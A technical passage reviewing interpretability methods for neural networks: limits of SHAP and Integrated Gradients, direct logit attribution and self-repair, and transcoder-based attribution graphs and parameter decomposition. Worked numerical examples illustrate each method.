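A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. They compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. If the average of Xⁿ over the baseline distribution is between 0.5 and 1, the signs differ with probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

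For example, if f(x) = x² − x and the baseline distribution has a mean of zero and an average square of 0.75, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so raising x would raise the output. With n = 2 and this baseline, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of the models in the family.

The proof assumes that the baseline distribution has a mean of zero, but the published statement omits this condition. The condition makes a large difference. With n = 2 and a single baseline at x = 0.8, the average of X² is 0.64, which is within the stated range, but the signs disagree for only about 2% of models. The average slope is a good guide to the slope at 1 when it is taken between 0.8 and 1, but not when it is taken over more distant points.

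Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tables on wine, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three contained small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They measured each network's actual behaviour by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its spread in either direction and recording the outputs.

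They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every dataset and task. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model near the input). On images, all the methods performed close to chance.

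The rule used to predict the direction of change probably made the results worse. It predicted that raising a feature would increase the output if the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold. But the sign of an attribution also depends on which side of the baseline the feature lies. In a linear model with a positive coefficient, a feature below its baseline receives a negative attribution, although raising it would increase the output. Many features lie below a baseline of average values, but none lie below a baseline of minimum values, and Integrated Gradients generally performed better with the minimum baseline. Dividing each attribution by the signed difference between the feature and its baseline would remove this source of error.

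The objection does not affect the theorem, which covers every rule, including one that divides by the distance. It also does not explain the poor results for sensitivity, where the rule ignored the sign. Bilodeau and colleagues chose a rule that resembles how other researchers had used attributions, so the experiment is fair evidence about common practice. It is weaker evidence about how much a more careful user could learn.

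### Recourse and robustness

An applicant rejected by a model may want to know what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call such a change recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that, in general, no method that gives a single attribution per feature can both be robust and always point towards available recourse. They call a method robust if a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the attributions. The result holds whether or not the attributions satisfy completeness.

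Suppose a model with one input accepts anyone whose value is at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change their value by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 can succeed only by moving up, and someone at −0.1 only by moving down. To point each in the right direction, an attribution must be positive for the first applicant and negative for the second. If it changes smoothly with the input, it must be zero somewhere between them. An applicant there who followed it would make no change, even though a change could get them accepted.

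Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. A method could avoid the problem by returning several attributions when there are several ways to get the desired outcome. For the applicant at 0, such a method could recommend either direction.

### Evaluating the model directly

Since anyone with access to a model can evaluate it, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest doing so. To test whether the output is sensitive to a feature, the user evaluates the model at n random points within the range of interest and looks for a change. If the model ignores the feature, the test never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, and its slope never exceeds L, the probability of detecting the change is

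1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For a single feature, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five evaluations detect the change 92% of the time. If the watermark on an X-ray covers ten pixels, and the model may respond only to particular combinations of their values, the same reliability requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. This number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and at the same rate 20 pixels would need about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no test can do much better in the worst case, though fewer evaluations may suffice for a model with a simpler structure.

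The impossibility theorem still applies to complete attributions when every model in the class obeys a limit on its slope, provided that the limit is not too strict for the constructions in the proof. Direct evaluation succeeds because it tests the part of the function that the user asks about.

### Which questions complete attributions can answer

Before the impossibility theorem appeared, Sundararajan and Najmi argued that dependence on a baseline can be an advantage. Someone whose loan application fails may ask why their score is lower than that of a typical successful applicant. If the baseline is a successful applicant of the same age, age receives no attribution, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. The theorem does not make this contrastive question illegitimate, because the question is about the difference between two specified cases, while the theorem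 is about how the output varies near one of them.

A contrastive question has a unique answer if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature. Completeness then requires that feature's attribution to equal the difference in output, which is the effect of resetting the feature to its baseline value. If several features differ and interact, the user must still choose how to divide their joint effect.

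Another reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that their theorem covers the worst case in a very rich class of models, while users often know more about their particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that additional assumptions can restore the missing information. If a model has no interactions and each feature's effect runs in only one direction, the sign of a feature's attribution shows that direction once we know whether the feature is above or below its baseline.

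Integrated Gradients also gives useful local information when the function is smooth and the baseline is near the input. Dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's change from its baseline value gives the average slope along the path. If the slope can change by at most M per unit of distance, and the baseline is a distance D from the input, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most MD/2. This bound is often hard to use, because a black baseline image is seldom near a photograph and few users know M for a large network.

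The assumption of no interactions is unsuitable for language models. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers cannot represent the linear or additive functions that many attribution methods use as simplified stand-ins for a model. The paper proposes a stand-in designed to match the structure of transformers and reports that it can reproduce a model's behaviour much more closely.

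Recent work has clarified the assumptions behind complete attributions but has not removed the need for them. Sarpong and Commey conclude in their 2026 survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can satisfy both requirements of the impossibility theorem, which shows that doing so guarantees little about a model's behaviour near an input. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

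Integrated Gradients also cannot distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues require networks with the same output for every input to receive the same attributions, and they acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

Attributions passed back through a network's layers can depend on its internal structure, but this does not necessarily make them more informative. Deep SHAP, a faster version of SHAP, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi consider two networks that compute x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the layer-by-layer attributions for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. Both sets sum to 1, but setting any one input to zero reduces the output to zero in either network.

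## Direct logit attribution: contributions that change when a component is removed

Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit, or score, into one contribution from each attention head and MLP, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide a model's output among its inputs. The contributions add up exactly to the logit in the run where researchers record them. If researchers remove a component and rerun the model, other components often contribute different amounts, so the logit may fall by much less than the removed component's original contribution.

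### How a logit becomes a sum

Direct logit attribution relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The final residual stream, r, is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Software usually joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products gives the same answer, so each head has a separate term in the sum.

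Before computing the logits, the model normalises the stream. In a common version, it divides r by σ(r), the root mean square of its entries. Let u be the vector of weights that turns the normalised stream into one token's logit, and let o_c be the vector that component c writes. Then

logit = (u · r) / σ(r) = Σ_c (u · o_c) / σ(r),

where the initial encoding counts as a component. Each term in the sum is a direct logit attribution.

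In the recorded run, the normalisation scale σ(r) is a fixed number, so the sum is exact. But σ(r) depends on every component, so removing one rescales the contributions of all the others. The logit is linear in the components' outputs only if researchers hold σ(r) at its recorded value. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis because it merges into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

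Removing a component with zero attribution can still change the logit, because it changes the scaling applied to the other components. Suppose that normalisation divides the stream by its length, and that the logit is the first entry of the result. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the logit is 3/5 = 0.6. The second component's attribution is zero, but removing it leaves a stream of (3, 0) with length 3, and the logit rises to 3/3 = 1.

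Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that comes from holding the LayerNorm scale fixed in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the scale and recorded the change in the logit. The attributions differed from these changes by 49% of the average change. They then fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of the scale. This version's predictions were only slightly worse, and its attributions had zero error.

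The sum also applies to logits, not probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a large contribution to one logit may make no difference to the prediction. Researchers therefore often measure each logit against the average, or study the difference between two tokens' logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) splits the probability itself, applying Integrated Gradients to the residual stream one layer at a time to obtain an exact sum across layers. The simpler method is still used, for example in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which splits a logit by head and by part of the prompt and ignores normalisation.

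### Direct and total effects

Suppose head A adds 3 to a token's logit and the rest of the model adds 2. A later head, B, adds nothing while A is working but adds 2.5 when A is missing.

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +3 | 0 | +2 | 5 |
| A removed | 0 | +2.5 | +2 | 4.5 |

Both rows sum exactly. A's direct effect is 3, because the logit would fall by 3 if everything else kept its recorded output. A's total effect is only 0.5, because B's output changes when A is removed. Researchers call the difference of 2.5 self-repair. Treating +3 as the effect of removing A ignores the change in B, just as a partial-equilibrium estimate ignores how abolishing unions would change non-union wages.

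Erasure occurs in another model, where head C adds 4 to the logit and a later head, D, reads C's output and adds −4. Both heads look important in a list of attributions, but their net contribution is zero. Removing C leaves D with nothing to cancel, so D adds 0 and the logit does not change. Removing D leaves C's +4 in place, so the logit rises by 4. Only D's attribution predicts the effect of removing the head.

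Ablating the early head alone would not distinguish these two models well, because the logit hardly changes in either. The attributions from the intact run do distinguish them, since B contributes 0 and D contributes −4. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use a similar pair of toy models to explain why direct and total effects can be uncorrelated, and found both patterns in a large language model.

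### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found heads like B in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". A few "name-mover" heads write the correct name, and several "backup" heads contribute more when researchers remove the name-movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name-movers reduces the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

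McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also disrupt later ones. When they removed the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

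At the middle layers, downstream changes were predictable and restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit on the removed attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the downstream response. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, like the previous-token head that feeds an induction head. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so this cannot be the general explanation.

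In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A rule such as "later layers restore 70%" may therefore describe an average without predicting any single case.

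Some of the repair required no response from later heads or MLPs. In Pythia models, the heads of the last layer have only normalisation after them, yet removing one often cost less than its direct effect. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If S and S′ are the scales before and after, the logit of the correct token changes by

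(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

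### Erasure in ordinary runs

Erasure can also occur without ablation. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear space in the residual stream by reading earlier outputs and writing their negatives, which they called memory management. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs in Chinchilla often lower the logit of the model's top token, and lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the token is ablated.

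*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) traces one case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads remove about 91% of it. To test whether the removal depends on the first-layer head's output, the researchers hid that output from the six heads. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the vector then remained, compared with 12% in a normal run. The direct attributions of the first-layer head and the six erasing heads were negatively correlated (−0.70).

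Janiak and colleagues also chose four prompts on which the early head had a large attribution. In one, something in a cupboard was either on the top or on the "bottom", and the attribution suggested that the head helped the model choose "bottom". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead, its attribution hardly changed, while those of four other heads changed a great deal. They conclude that the early head does not directly contribute to these predictions, but the test shows only that the head does not use the prompt to select the word. A constant contribution is still a term in the sum, even if later heads cancel it.

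This was one head in one small model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in much larger ones. It compares what successive layers write using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew stronger during training.

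Two layers could write opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up and down in the input to the next. The next layer's opposition rose almost in proportion to the scaling, so it depends on the previous layer's output. When they removed that output, some layers began to write in the direction of the missing vector, which resembles self-repair.

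The similarity compares whole vectors, so it does not measure how much of any one token's attribution the next layer cancels. The pattern was also absent in GPT-2 and Phi. Since many studies of direct attribution use GPT-2, they may understate how often later layers cancel what earlier layers wrote in other models.

### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that self-repair occurs because some later components always counteract an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. Removing the earlier component weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. For example, if an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds with −0.7x, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. This explanation is simpler than the one the word "repair" suggests, in which a later component detects a loss and reacts to it. Rushing and Nanda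 had already described the same mechanism in individual neurons, but they thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse. At each step they measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. If r is a later component and λ is the strength of the signal, the proposed law is

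E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is what the component contributes when the signal is zero and γ_r is a fixed slope. With a negative slope, the component is a counterweight.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at three strengths also predicted fairly well the contributions at strengths in between. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

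Gong and colleagues describe the backups in the same name task as dormant. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so researchers can't use any score based on these measurements to distinguish the two until they remove the main components. But the actual backup heads are not perfectly dormant, because together they contribute 0.57 in the intact model.

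Halving A's output instead of removing it can distinguish the two descriptions. A head that responds in proportion would add 1.25, while a head that responds only when A is removed entirely would add nothing. The straight lines are evidence for a proportional response, at least for true-or-false judgements. It is unknown whether a proportional response also explains self-repair when a model writes longer text.

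Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below the earlier estimate of 30%. The two figures are compatible because changing a neuron's signal from "true" to "false" does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a whole head usually does.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grows after the main heads are removed. In the name task, this measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model alone. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. The method was less reliable in 12 further tests. Its scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

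### What direct attribution is good for

One run of the model gives the direct attribution of every component, while ablating components one by one takes a run for each. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's design and divided its logits among 46,080 components, each a neuron or a channel of an attention head. Removing the components with the largest contributions lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions, so the attributions overstated the effect of removal. They still identified components that matter, since removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%.

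They were much worse at identifying a set that could produce the answer alone. Oskin kept the eight components with the largest contributions and switched off all the others at that position in the text. The model gave the same token in only 7% of cases. A search that also restored the components feeding the ones already kept found sets with a median size of eight that did reproduce it. Ranking components by total effect can fail in the same way. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that restoring components in order of their individual effects brought no improvement for the first 50 and required almost all of them. (It calls its method direct logit attribution, but it replaces each component's activity and measures the logit, which gives a total effect.)

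An exact sum also does not determine how many components count as responsible. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times the net total. In the model with 46,080 components, 53 were enough to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 were needed to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values. Oskin prefers the net total because the opposing contributions are spread thinly across components and seem to come mostly from general maintenance of the residual stream.

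Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete self-repair is a limited problem for researchers who only need to know whether a component matters. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay at the top even when their measured effects contain large errors. The argument is weaker on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, such as the name task in GPT-2 small. Direct attribution can be the better guide to what the intact model does on these tasks, because an ablation makes the main heads look almost irrelevant. Researchers also use direct attribution to locate self-repair, by comparing each component's direct contribution before and after an ablation.

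Using heads A and B from the earlier example, the table shows what evidence different conclusions need.

| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A added 3 to the logit on this prompt | Direct attribution |
| The logit would fall by 3 without A if the scale and all other outputs stayed fixed | Direct attribution |
| The logit would fall by 3 if someone removed A | Ablation of A |
| A uses the prompt to choose the token | A test that changes A's input |
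| Another head would take over from A | Direct attributions before and after ablating A |
| B plays no part, even as a backup | Ablation of B, both alone and together with heads it might replace |

Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct attribution with interventions and testing it on varied prompts, since averaging over many prompts can cancel spurious results. Ablating one component at a time may still not be enough. On the name task in GPT-2 small, removing the main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

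## Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition: sums made exact by construction

Direct logit attribution usually treats a whole MLP as one term, although its thousands of neurons take part in many unrelated computations. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because many respond to a mixture of concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. To find more meaningful parts, circuit tracing trains a second network to imitate the MLPs, while parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights. Both methods add a remainder that makes the sum exact, however good or bad the other terms are.

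### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each active feature adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activation. Researchers can therefore trace one feature's effect on a later one without working through the MLP's neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits.

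Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended it at the AI company Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoders, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(E^ℓ x^ℓ) and ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D^{k→ℓ} a^k.

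The matrix E^ℓ determines what the features respond to, and the matrices D^{k→ℓ} determine what they contribute to ŷ^ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷ^ℓ and the true MLP output at every layer, and a sparsity penalty keeps most features inactive.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

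A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so it was harder than ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on different prompts, so the two figures don't show how much transcoders have improved.

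### An exact graph for one prompt

Errors accumulate as the replacement model runs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record each transcoder error, e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, where y^ℓ is the true MLP output, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the normalisation scales and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other position. The corrected model's activations and logits match the original's exactly on that prompt.

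With these quantities fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to feature t, before its threshold, is

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t},

where the sum runs over everything earlier in the model that contributes to t, a_s is the activation of source s, and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph draws each product a_s w_{s→t} as an edge. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

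This sum is exact because the error node, like Solow's residual, is defined as whatever makes the equation balance. If an MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node is 3. If a much worse transcoder predicts −4, the error node is 14, and the sum is still 10. The equality would hold even for a transcoder with random weights. Training and the prompt determine which features are active, how strongly they connect and how large the errors are, and these are empirical findings about the transcoder and its fit to the model.

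Error nodes sometimes make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with the letters of the request scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Freezing attention leaves out part of the mechanism even when the errors are small. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the induction head's matching of the two uses of "Aunt" is part of the frozen attention pattern.

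### What the graph scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from errors. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The completeness score is the share of these inputs that comes from tokens and features, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. This score is different from both the exact-sum property called completeness and circuit completeness. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through the graph all the way back to the prompt.

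Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B promotes the output. If an error node supplies 10% of the input at each of the three steps, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and the scores for this prompt were as follows.

| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
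|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer version has a higher replacement score partly because its paths are shorter, so there are fewer steps where errors can enter. On another prompt, the paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

Both scores describe the local replacement model and can be computed without intervening on the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore groups the replacement score with measures of reconstruction, and separately measures whether the whole replacement model behaves like the original. The published diagrams also show only part of the scored graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and then group similar features by hand.

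### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its cases is addition, which Ameisen and colleagues also describe in detail for the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

The graph contains several parallel routes to the answer, 95. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other routes carry the approximate size of the numbers and promote sums near 92. Features close to the output combine the last digit with the approximate size.

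An intermediate step such as the lookup feature has to exist, because a single threshold unit cannot recognise a particular sum. Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds zero. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, added together, equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, added together, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the unit is active for both sums equal to 5, this combined total is positive, so the unit must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This argument applies to the original model's neurons as well as to transcoder features, but it doesn't show which intermediate step the model uses.

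To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal activations, with attention still frozen.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Last-digit route suppressed, size route mostly intact, answer 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Last-digit route suppressed, size route mostly intact, answer 91 |
| Lookup for 6 + 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
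| Approximate size of either number | Size route suppressed, last-digit route unaffected |

These results are good evidence that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size in separate pathways, but weaker evidence about how it calculates the last digit. The answer 98 would make sense if the model were adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues note this mismatch. They also report that they first thought the lookup feature represented sums that end in 5, and corrected the label only after plotting its activity on all two-digit additions.

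Work that did not use transcoders also supports the broad picture. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied individual neurons and found that language models add by combining several rough rules about size and remainders.

Part of each intervention's success is guaranteed. If feature A directly activates feature B, and B activates C, then reducing A must reduce B's input by almost exactly the amount on the edge from A to B, because the experiment repeats the graph's arithmetic with attention frozen. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they get this result "for free". The intervention is informative when it tests whether C and the output also change as the graph predicts. It tests only the direction of those changes, because the researchers often had to reverse features, instead of just switching them off, to get a clear effect. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used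 the one with the largest effect.

They also ablated every feature in the graph over 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was a substantial 0.72, but the comparison used absolute values and so did not test whether the graph had the right sign. The original model and the local replacement model match exactly when nothing is changed. When they made the same change in both, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the responses.

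### The same outputs by another route

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original model's, even though a different computation could produce the same outputs. The features belong to the transcoder, but researchers measure the effect of changing them in the original model.

The developers have raised the same concern. Olah, who co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, constructed the absolute-value example, in which a transcoder memorised a repeated input. The sparsity penalty encouraged this because a single memorised feature incurred a smaller penalty than several general ones. Olah's main reply is that transcoders must predict the result of every layer, not just the final output. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory contents had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

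That reply is less convincing for cross-layer transcoders, because an early-layer feature can supply a later layer's result. Suppose a network's first layer determines whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer determines whether both are true. If each variable is 0 or 1, both are true for four of the sixteen possible inputs. A cross-layer transcoder could use one early feature for each of these four and write the answer directly into the second layer's output. It would match both layers' outputs on every input, but the graph would omit the second layer's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism.

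The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues base a feature's penalty on the length of all the vectors it writes, concatenated. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, this length is √4 = 2 times the length for one layer, so the penalty at most doubles. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would together incur four times the single-layer penalty.

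Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of unfaithfulness in their own graphs. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". In the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate one another through a path of length seven, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder combines the Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappears from the graph. They write that the cross-layer version is unfaithful if the original model works the way the per-layer graph shows. The paper on unfaithful circuits also found preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder can produce sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Without a known mechanism to compare against, the disagreement does not show which circuit is wrong.

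Olah proposes training a transcoder to match the MLP's slopes as well as its outputs. In the absolute-value network, each output depends only on the corresponding input, so its slope with respect to every other input is zero. The memorised feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs of the repeated example. Penalising the difference in slopes removed this feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah does not recommend an exact match, because superposition probably adds slopes that are not worth reproducing.

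Recent tests on models with known features give transcoders some support. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them with sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing an MLP's output from that output itself. The vectors that the transcoder's features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. But the transcoder's vectors still differed substantially from the true ones despite an almost perfect fit, with a normalised reconstruction error of 0.01. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". These features correspond to actual parts of the original model, but they may be no easier to interpret than neurons.

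Some researchers still draw conclusions about mechanisms from matching outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* found no circuits of a certain kind in its smallest model and takes the 98.7% output agreement to rule out a poor decomposition as the cause. High agreement makes that explanation less likely, but a transcoder that takes a shortcut could match the outputs just as often while omitting the circuit.

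### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the original model's weights into pieces instead of building a substitute network. The pieces have the same form as the original weights, so researchers can run a network made from any combination of them. Removing a piece is therefore a definite change to the original model, whereas changing a transcoder feature may not correspond to any change in the model's weights.

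*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version. It trains a set of components, each of which can span all the network's weights, to meet three conditions:

- The components sum to the original weights, which the method's developers call faithfulness.
- A few components are enough to reproduce the output on any one input (minimality).
- Each component is a low-rank matrix, or several, and so has a simple structure (simplicity).

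During training, the method uses gradients to estimate how important each component is for an input. It then runs the network with the sum of the most important components as its weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's.

Requiring the components to sum to W barely restricts them, since A and W − A sum to W for any matrix A of the same shape. The simplicity condition rules out another trivial decomposition, in which one component is the whole network.

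The method recovered the expected components in three toy models. One stores many features in fewer dimensions and reconstructs its input x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W handles one input feature, and few features are active at once, so the network needs only a few columns for any input. The expected components are therefore matrices that each contain one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They sum to W, and each has rank one, the simplest structure a nonzero matrix can have. The other two models compute more functions than they have neurons and spread their representations across layers.

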